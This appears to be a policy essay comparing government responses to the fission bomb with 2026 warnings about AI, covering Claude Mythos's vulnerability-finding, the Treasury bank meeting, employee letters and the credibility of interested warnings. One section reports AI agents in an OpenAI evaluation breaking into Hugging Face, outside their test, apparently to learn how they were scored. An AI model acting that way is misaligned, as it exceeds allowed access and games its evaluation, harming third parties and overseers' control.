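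Officials can also miss a danger because it is rare. Trying a product shows them what it usually does, but not necessarily the worst it might do. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. An official who tries it a hundred times has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a company that handles ten million conversations a day would face the problem about a thousand times daily.

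A commercial product is strongest as evidence of its current usefulness. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that many of the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview use it to write security fixes and check software before release. The *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, a list of evaluations on gwern.net, includes an account of using the model to secure the Firefox browser, with the summary that Firefox had more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. That increase is hard to explain as advertising, because Firefox's developers had to deal with the bugs.

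Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that when a company calls its own product dangerous, critics often see the warning as a strange form of marketing. Its author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, therefore asked outside experts for their views. Alex Stamos, former security chief at Facebook and Yahoo, considered the company's effort to fix software flaws necessary. He expected that in about six months, freely downloadable models would be as good as Anthropic's at finding bugs.

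Anthropic could not publish its best evidence either, because describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had identified tens of thousands of flaws but had announced few of them because only a small fraction had been fixed. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Once the company reveals the details, anyone can confirm that they match the code and that the company had them when it published the code. Until then, outsiders cannot judge from the code whether the flaw is serious.

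### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

The public first heard of Mythos in late March, when Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft announcement that called the model "a step change" and warned that attackers would soon outpace defenders. The official announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. It reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

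Anthropic described three cases in which the software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. A 16-year-old flaw in video software was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

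Anthropic's own testers worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into usable attack techniques and assemble those into a complete attack. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so other developers could expect to reach the same point. The company gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems first.

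Officials knew about Mythos before the public did. Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior officials, including some at the federal agency responsible for cybersecurity and the government centre that tests AI models, on the model's offensive and defensive abilities. It also offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, but on the day of the announcement Platformer could not tell whether anyone was accepting the offer.

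About a week earlier, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held a call with the heads of the main AI companies and two security firms to question them about the safety of their models and how to respond to attacks, according to a CNBC report summarised in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* describes an April call in more detail. Vance, whom a White House briefing had helped to alarm, told the executives that "we all need to work together on this" because the new models could disrupt banks, hospitals and water plants in small towns, where local governments could not cope with such attacks.

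These may have been two calls. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places Vance's appeal in the same week as a report that unauthorised users had got into Mythos, which would put it after the release. If CNBC's date for the first call is right, senior officials were taking the matter seriously before any public product or independent test existed, and they must have relied largely on what companies and their own staff told them.

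On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, but JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Many were already in Washington for another meeting. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems.

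Most of this comes from unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the Treasury meeting on television that Friday. He added that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic gave a different reason in its announcement, that it first needed safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major lenders about Mythos the same day.

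A week after the meeting, Bessent called the model "a step function change in abilities", according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. He explained this as going from "x to the 10th power to x to the 12th", which is not a measurement anyone could check. He was evidently convinced without the kind of figure Bush took to Roosevelt.

The government was fighting Anthropic in court throughout, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Officials who disliked the company had reason to dismiss its claims, and some did. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* quotes one of them: "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government." Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei in person later in April. A Trump adviser said Wiles went partly to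 find out which of the claims were nonsense.

By early May OpenAI had previewed a model with similar abilities, which weakened the suspicion that Anthropic had exaggerated its own model's abilities to sell it. The administration had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access, the Journal reported, and was considering the executive order that Trump issued in June. On 14 May Senator Banks's office (2026) published a letter asking the administration to brief his staff on what Mythos meant for national security and for relations between government and private companies.

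### Why the risk to banks persuaded

General warnings had drawn a very different response six months earlier. In October 2025, Anthropic cautioned against pretending that AI could not threaten humanity, and the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025).

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve are responsible for dealing with threats to bank payments, but no particular department is responsible for threats to humanity. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that Bessent became more involved in AI policy after financial institutions warned him about critical infrastructure. One of their worries was Fedwire, the Federal Reserve system that banks use to send each other money instantly. It carried more than $283 trillion in the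 first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of its traffic if it failed.

Bessent could see the danger without accepting a new theory about AI. Banks had worked with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve for years on other ways of moving money during an outage, and Mythos made such an outage more likely. The warning also came from banks, which were not selling the model. Officials could respond at once by telling banks to find and fix their flaws before attackers had similar tools.

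The stronger evidence may explain the difference as much as the better choice of subject does. In October 2025, Anthropic had no model that could do what Mythos did, so nobody knows whether a vague warning backed by Mythos or a warning about banks backed by an older model would have worked. The banks' history suggests that both strong evidence and the right subject were necessary. Mueller says bank leaders had long raised similar concerns about the payment system, but only the new models brought Bessent so far into AI policy.

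The demonstration convinced much of the government that the cyber risk was real, but it did not necessarily change officials' minds about AI in general. Sacks said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", and that he did not think it was one if everyone used AI tools to strengthen their security. Some administration officials and congressional aides feared that the White House was overreacting.

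### Evidence from an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

An incident counters the objection that a company is exaggerating to sell its product. The attack harmed another company's security and embarrassed OpenAI, which had no commercial reason to invent it. It was also evidence of behaviour that an official would be unlikely to see by trying a chatbot. Mythos had shown what a model could do when someone directed it to attack, whereas these agents attacked a target outside their test.

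People could still disagree about the cause of the attack. When California sued OpenAI in November, it alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Someone who accepts that may conclude that OpenAI was careless and a more careful developer would have had no trouble, while someone else may conclude that any developer would find agents of this kind hard to contain. One incident is not enough to settle the question, and officials who wait for enough incidents to settle it will not act until those incidents have already happened.

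### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would ever create general agreement that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was close. He started with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire as smoke began to enter the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three students with no actors, nobody reported the smoke.

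Yudkowsky thinks people in a room filling with smoke look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone sees only calm faces. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He expects AI to produce smoke but no alarm, partly because experts can always explain an achievement away. Before a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, some people thought this would require progress towards general intelligence. Afterwards they could say chess was easier than it looked. Leading researchers also said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it, or once AI seemed truly intelligent to them, but by then AGI would practically exist.

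Fermi is one of Yudkowsky's main examples. By Yudkowsky's account, Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one himself. If Fermi could not foresee it, people who knew less had little chance of doing so. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

The example supports part of the argument, because it shows that an expert's doubt is a poor reason to do nothing. Even Fermi's 90 percent doubt left a one-in-ten chance, which was enough to justify an investigation. But by the end of 1941, a year before Fermi's reactor worked, calculations had convinced the British and American governments that a bomb could be built. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that only some scientists and officials held this belief, and that the public was not alarmed until Hiroshima. He could add that AI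 has no calculation like the one in the MAUD report, so even scientists and officials are harder to convince.

The Treasury meeting of 7 April is a better test, because it did for banking much of what an alarm does. The bank chiefs heard the same warning together from the two officials who mattered most to them, and each knew the others had heard it, so none had to fear looking foolish for spending money on the problem. An event well short of AGI can therefore create shared belief about a particular capability among people responsible for a particular risk.

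Yudkowsky's prediction was about AGI, and the events of 2026 fit it fairly well. Each piece of evidence gave some people a reason for alarm and others a reason to discount it. One commenter on the essay guessed that an AI-related catastrophe might change the public's attitude at once, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. The Hugging Face break-in was far milder and led to a lawsuit about one company's safeguards.

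Another reader objected, more practically, that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so a government might choose some advance beforehand, even a fairly arbitrary one, and train itself to react when it came. The banks had done something similar by preparing for years for a payment outage. For AI, a government could decide in advance which test result would count and how it would respond. If the British government had chosen the first successful attack on AISI's simulated industrial equipment, it would have had to act in May 2026.

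## Who warns the government and why it listens or does not

A calculation or test result has no effect until someone takes it to an official who can act, and that official must then decide whether to trust the person. The difficulty with fission was reaching officials, because only a handful of physicists understood why fission mattered and one slow official could keep their findings from everyone else. Washington constantly receives warnings about AI from company chiefs, employees, academics and campaigners, and officials who discount these warnings often do so because of who gives them.

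### Through Einstein and Sachs

Leo Szilard fled Germany for London in 1933 and began trying to interest a government in chain reactions before anyone had discovered fission. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein explains that Szilard used his secret patent of 1934 to present the idea to British military and technical staff, hoping they would fund experiments. They did not, and Wellerstein thinks they had good reason. The patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody had observed, and Szilard wanted to start his search with iridium, 15 places from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", and an official who met him in 1934 could not have known whether to believe him.

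By 1939 Szilard was in the United States, and fission had supplied the missing process. As a recent immigrant he had little standing in Washington, so he turned to Albert Einstein, another refugee from Nazi Germany and the most famous scientist alive. Szilard drafted a letter, which Physics World dates to 2 August, and Einstein signed it. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, took it to the White House in October. Sachs already knew about fission, and by Wellerstein's account the letter gave him an occasion to raise it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt called in his aide, General Edwin Watson, and told him, "Pa! This requires action!"

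The letter was more tentative than its reputation suggests. Einstein and Szilard wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium would almost certainly be achieved soon, but that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. The government's response was also modest. By November the Uranium Committee had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments (Library of Congress, 2020).

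Government money was slow to arrive, and Szilard suggested to Einstein that he would publish an article he had been withholding if the government did not pay. In *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, Szilard's biographer William Lanouette calls this blackmail in effect. The physicists who warned Roosevelt were not entirely disinterested, since they wanted him to fund their own research. But the first grant was $6,000, too little for anyone to suspect them of inventing a danger to get rich.

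Other experts doubted the danger. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that fission bombs were still too speculative to worry much about, and Niels Bohr thought separating the uranium would take a factory the size of a country. Ord writes that many scientists were unsure whether to pursue the bomb because the industrial effort seemed impossible. An official who consulted several leading physicists in early 1940 could easily have heard more doubt than alarm.

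### Getting round Briggs

In 1941 the British sent the MAUD report to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Uranium Committee in Washington. Briggs filed it without showing it to the committee's scientists. When no answer came, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why. He told Ernest Lawrence, a leading experimental physicist at Berkeley, about the British results. Ord credits Oliphant and Lawrence with championing the case in Washington.

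They found Vannevar Bush receptive. His research organisation had absorbed the Uranium Committee in 1940, so the most important document on the subject had for a time been in the files of one of his subordinates. Wellerstein says that Bush then "staged something of a coup". With Lawrence and Arthur Compton, he took uranium research away from the old committee and sped it up. Wellerstein considers Bush probably the most important person in getting the Manhattan Project started, because only he had both the power and the will to turn a small experimental programme into one that produced bombs.

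Szilard had reached the president and got a committee, while Oliphant reached scientists and administrators a level or two lower and helped to get a bomb programme. This was partly because Oliphant had a calculation that other physicists could check, whereas Szilard had only a possibility. It also mattered whom they persuaded. Roosevelt had passed Szilard's warning to Briggs, who had neither the authority nor, apparently, the inclination to do much about it, but Bush could change the programme himself.

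### Trusted on physics, not on policy

Once the government believed the physicists, it kept several of them away from decisions. In late 1941 Bush considered asking Einstein for help with separating uranium but decided against it. According to Wellerstein's *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), Einstein's approach to physics was poorly suited to practical problems, and officials thought him politically unreliable. The FBI had a thick file on him. General Groves became so tired of Szilard's unsolicited advice that he wanted him imprisoned as a security risk, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, prevented it (Physics Today, 1987).

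In *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak observes that officials trusted the scientists' physics but not their politics, and continually spied on them. Bohr appealed to both Roosevelt and Churchill for international control of atomic energy, without success.

Physicists like Oliphant, who said that a bomb was possible, were offering the government a weapon, whereas Bohr was asking it to give one up. Most of today's warnings about advanced AI are closer to Bohr's request, because the people making them want companies and governments to hold back.

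### How much the advocates achieved

Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, to find out whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. Szilard and Einstein alerted Roosevelt, who created the Uranium Committee in response, but the committee does not appear to have caused the American programme to speed up later.

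Other people had told Roosevelt about fission before Einstein's letter arrived, and the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into it. Wellerstein thinks that if Einstein had never written, some part of the government would have set up a similar committee and the bomb would have arrived at about the same time, though he admits this is speculation. The committee set up after the letter may have kept some physicists working on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

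The Nuclear Museum takes the opposite view and calls the letter "vital", pointing to how quickly Roosevelt set up the committee. That is good evidence that the letter led to the committee, but the museum would also have to show that the committee led to the bomb, and the events of 1941 suggest otherwise. Early that year, the committee's work had left scientific administrators thinking that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon, and it was the British who changed the administrators' minds.

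The government helped make the letter famous by inserting it in many early copies of the Smyth Report. Wellerstein reads this as self-justification, because few people would argue with a decision that the world's best-known pacifist seemed to have urged. The fission model's fourth claim, that a few experts convince the government, is still broadly right about 1941. But the popular image of a genius writing to a president comes partly from government publicity.

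Grace's study also found that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's paper on the neutrons from fission led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, so a paper in an ordinary scientific journal did more to alert governments than any private appeal. Advocates such as Oliphant seem to have mainly influenced how fast a government went from paying attention to believing, and much less whether it heard of fission at all.

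### A crowd of public warnings

People who warn about AI can do so publicly, without an intermediary like Alexander Sachs, who took Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed that call, including five Nobel laureates. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against loosening limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

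Employees of several AI developers published the best-known letter of 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked Washington to back international work on the technology and institutions that governments and companies would need to control the speed of automated AI research.

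According to Willison (2026), an early copy of the statement listed 1,171 signatories, and the number reached 1,324 within days. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes a count of the first evening's signatures alongside staff numbers from LinkedIn for comparison.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
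|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Most employees had not signed the letter, but they had had only a day to do so, and not signing did not necessarily mean they disagreed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which made signing less risky than it might seem. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a saved copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026).

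The mild wording attracted signatures but made the letter less clear. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the signatories had written only that a good outcome was "not guaranteed", when experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90. He argued that nobody would keep a bridge open during a dispute like that. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because many signatories would not have signed a stronger statement. The Decoder also noted that the signatories disagreed with one another. An official could learn from the letter that many insiders wanted a way to slow down, but not how likely any of them thought a disaster was.

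The industry was also divided over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Days earlier, another open letter had defended them. Anthropic did not sign it, and three days later published its own position, which stressed the danger of people using powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. In July 2026, an official could hear several different conclusions within a week, all from people who build AI.

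### Why an interested warning counts for less

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real, and an adviser warns her about it. How much more should she believe in it? The answer depends on how often the adviser would warn her if the danger were real, and how often if it were not. Call her starting belief *p* and the two warning rates *a* and *b*. By Bayes' theorem, her belief after the warning should be

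*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In a hypothetical set of 100 possible dangers, 10 are real. An adviser with nothing to gain warns of 80 percent of the real dangers and 10 percent of the others, giving 8 correct warnings and 9 false alarms. One of these warnings should therefore raise an official's belief that the danger is real from 10 percent to 47 percent. If a company that benefits from alarm warns of 90 percent of the real dangers and 60 percent of the others, it gives 9 correct warnings and 54 false alarms, so one of its warnings should raise her belief only to 14 percent.

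| Who warns | Rate if danger is real (*a*) | Rate if it is not (*b*) | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with nothing to gain | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Company that benefits from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% |

The company misses fewer real dangers than the adviser does, but its warning is weaker evidence because it would probably have given one even if there were no danger. The warning is still some evidence, so an official who hears it would be mistaken to conclude that the danger is less likely than she had thought because a company is talking it up.

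Additional warnings add evidence only if their sources are independent. If a dozen such companies judged independently and all warned her, her belief should rise to 94 percent. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were far more numerous, but most worked for three companies, where they had seen much of the same evidence and had similar financial interests, so their signatures amount to many fewer than a thousand separate pieces of evidence.

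The dispute over Amodei's proposals is largely about whether the company's false-alarm rate is closer to 60 percent or 10 percent. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that most businesses have always fought limits on competition. If frightening people drives away an AI company's customers and brings in regulators, the company has little reason to raise a false alarm. Lowering its false-alarm rate from 60 to 10 percent would raise the probability that its warning is true from 14 to 50 percent.

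### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's charge

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and government power over the pace of frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or release. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

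David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that the many businesses adapting small models cannot.

The argument is a serious objection to the first two elements. A rule that cost every developer $10 million a year (an invented figure) would be trivial for Anthropic but ruinous for a start-up. Congress could exempt small models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those as well, especially ones that people can download and strip of safeguards. The argument is a weaker objection to the speed limit, which would most restrict companies that use their best models to build better ones, including Anthropic. But Anthropic is ahead, and a rule that slows everyone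 may make it harder for others to catch up.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar objection without sharing Sacks's opposition to regulation. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He wants to take Amodei's warning seriously enough to stop trusting Amodei with so much power. Noah (2026), also writing from the left, calls Trump a fool in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Both writers judge the warning separately from the remedy, since a company can be right that a danger exists and still propose the solution that suits it best.

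Officials have other reasons for distrust. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers complain that AI executives promise prosperity and predict doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, said he could hardly imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe. Administration officials were annoyed that Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told the government on 8 October and published an account the next evening. One official said, "They were hiding the ball." The company replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews.

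Anthropic then proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it had generally opposed overriding them, and one of its senior policy staff later retreated from parts of the bill. An official who cannot judge the technology herself judges the people warning her about it, and a company that changes its position within weeks gives her a reason to wait, even though none of this bears on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

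By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Congress had passed nothing, and the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Distrust of the companies only partly explains this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Trump had dismissed calls for regulation and his party had followed him, but expects a different response when Democrats take control of Congress in January. The administration had nevertheless acted on AI earlier in the year, when it suspended or delayed several powerful models because of what they could do, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

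### Warnings that cost something

A company or employee can make a warning more credible by making a sacrifice that someone who did not believe the warning would not make. Such an act can be rare and still add credibility, as long as it is much rarer when the danger is not real.

Suppose the official who sees a 14 percent chance of danger after a company's warning then learns that one of its senior researchers has resigned in protest. If a researcher would resign 20 percent of the time when the danger is real and 1 percent of the time when it is not, the official should raise her estimate to 77 percent. But a resignation shows that the researcher is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. If worried researchers would resign 10 percent of the time, rather than 1 percent, when the danger is not real, the official should raise her estimate only to 25 percent.

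In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged other safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. People who follow that advice gain credibility but lose access, and because capabilities are doubling every few months, what they know about unreleased models soon goes out of date.

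Staff who remain can lose their jobs. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job and that the company had objected to how it was done. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

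Whoever is right about the dismissals, the three researchers feared that the company's messages about them had discouraged open disagreement. If so, officials lose information and may not notice. Suppose fear cuts the chance that an employee would speak up about a real danger from 80 percent to 20 percent. The employee's silence, once good evidence that all was well, would then be weak evidence. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. An official would need to hear from the employees themselves to judge how many hold these views and why.

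Companies can also make choices that hurt their own business. Anthropic gave up sales in April by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Amodei wrote in November that the company had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Such a delay sets a company back if its rivals keep working, but outsiders cannot tell whether the model would have been ready on time anyway. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This pause is weaker evidence, because a company that has just lost control of its agents has reason to stop work whatever it thinks about AI in general.

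In September, Sacks asked for a larger sacrifice. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down themselves and stop asking for anything in return, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. If one company slowed down for a long time, with no new law to protect it from competitors, that would be hard to dismiss as lobbying. But a company that sincerely feared AI might still refuse. Experts told Nolan that a company acting alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals, which could leave the world no safer. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that the company does not believe its own warning.

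Letting outsiders check is cheaper and may persuade more people. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. If their pay and careers do not depend on the company's success, their warnings are closer to those of an adviser with nothing to gain. In 1941 Bush could have American scientists repeat the calculation, so he did not have to judge whether Oliphant was sincere. Evaluators can do something similar for AI, but only if the company cooperates, and it may still withhold some evidence from the public.

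### When independent experts disagree

Removing commercial interest would not produce agreement. In its update of 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its predictions much earlier. The update's authors all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

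On the same day, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too think AI will transform society and its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect most of the effects to arrive at the pace at which people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it leads to superintelligence, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

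Much therefore depends on how open-ended AI research is. If it is mostly writing code and running experiments with measurable results, recent progress in programming should carry over, and the AI Futures Project's dates are plausible. If it depends mainly on judging which questions are worth asking, the gap that Kapoor and his colleagues describe would slow progress. METR's November findings support both sides, since METR estimated a large speed-up at Anthropic but found that models designed poor evaluations when left to choose their own.

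Fermi's and Bohr's doubts about the bomb gave officials a reason to do little. An official could cite Kapoor and his colleagues for the same purpose, but that would misread them. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes Sacks saying of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." Kapoor and his colleagues reject the most dramatic forecasts, but they do not conclude that the government can leave safety to developers.

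A better estimate of the critical mass settled most of the argument about fission within months. No comparable figure would settle the argument about AI, although the forecasts do predict different things. The AI Futures Project's central prediction is that AI will have replaced the best human researchers by the end of 2027. Waiting until then would test the prediction, but if it is correct, a government that waited will be dealing with systems that improve faster than its staff can study them.

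## War, rivalry and deadlines

In 1941, the American officials judging the bomb also had a forecast they could test only by waiting, but the approach of war made waiting look more dangerous than being wrong. The war gave them an enemy who might build the bomb first, a budget large enough to make the bomb a small item, and a deadline after which the weapon would be useless. The fission model's fifth claim is that war, or the fear of a rival, turns belief into commitment. That happened in the United States, but in Germany the same war led the army to give up the project.

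### What the war supplied

Fear of Germany was part of the case for a bomb from the start. Frisch and Peierls told the British government in 1940 that no shelter would protect a city, and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one. They wanted production to begin quickly even if Britain never meant to attack with the weapon. Their argument required only the possibility of a German bomb programme, not evidence of one. Frisch later explained, in a passage Ord quotes, that the idea for a bomb was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

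The war also made the bomb look cheap. By Ord's count, the American programme cost about as much as nine days of war spending. The United States spent almost three times as much on clothing for the war, and 1.3 times as much on small-arms ammunition. Over three years, the war took roughly half of everything the country produced. Losing the money spent on the bomb would have barely affected the government's budget.

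Vannevar Bush set the deadline by asking whether uranium would be useful if the country soon went to war. Gosling describes Bush's disappointment with two scientific reviews in 1941. The May review predicted no bomb before 1945, and the July review promised no immediate applications. The MAUD report then said that a bomb could be ready in about two years, soon enough to affect the war. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944 if everyone hurried. Roosevelt replied two days later that the work should be pushed with due regard to time, which was "very much of the essence".

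Gosling describes the project as going, within months, from little money and no deadline to plenty of money and too little time. In May 1942 the scientists in charge had to recommend a way of making the material for a bomb. They could not tell which of four methods was best, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. With more time, a government could have tested them and chosen one.

### Why the German army gave up

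The German government had been the first to hear of fission, and its army had a uranium project from the first month of the war. But until the autumn of 1941 Germany was winning and, as Walker puts it, did not appear to need powerful new weapons. A few dozen scientists worked on separating uranium and on model reactors, and made modest progress.

The invasion of the Soviet Union then stalled. In December 1941 an order went out to stop any research that would not produce results in time for use in the war, according to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* The army decided that uranium research would not do so and handed the project to the civilian Reich Research Council. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, told a military delegation that he doubted an atomic bomb was feasible, and the idea of a German bomb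 was abandoned, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*.

The research continued. *Selling Uranium* (Walker, 2024) describes how the scientists, who risked losing their exemption from front-line service, began to promote their work. They did not promise bombs, but they stressed how powerful these weapons would be and warned that the Americans, who had much greater resources, were apparently working on them. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, supported the research generously. Fear of a rival was therefore enough to keep a small German project going, but it could not speed up the making of a bomb.

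Time pressure weakened the case for a German bomb both when Germany was winning the war and when it was losing. In 1940 the war seemed likely to end before anyone could finish a bomb, and by 1942 the German army needed new weapons much sooner than physicists could supply a bomb.

Germany did fund another enormous weapon, the V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues put its cost at two billion marks, about as large a burden on the German economy as the Manhattan Project was on the American one. The uranium project got about ten million marks, one two-hundredth as much. By their account, Speer started the V-2 programme only after becoming convinced that an atomic bomb was futile. The rocket improved on a known technology, so he could expect to use it before the war ended.

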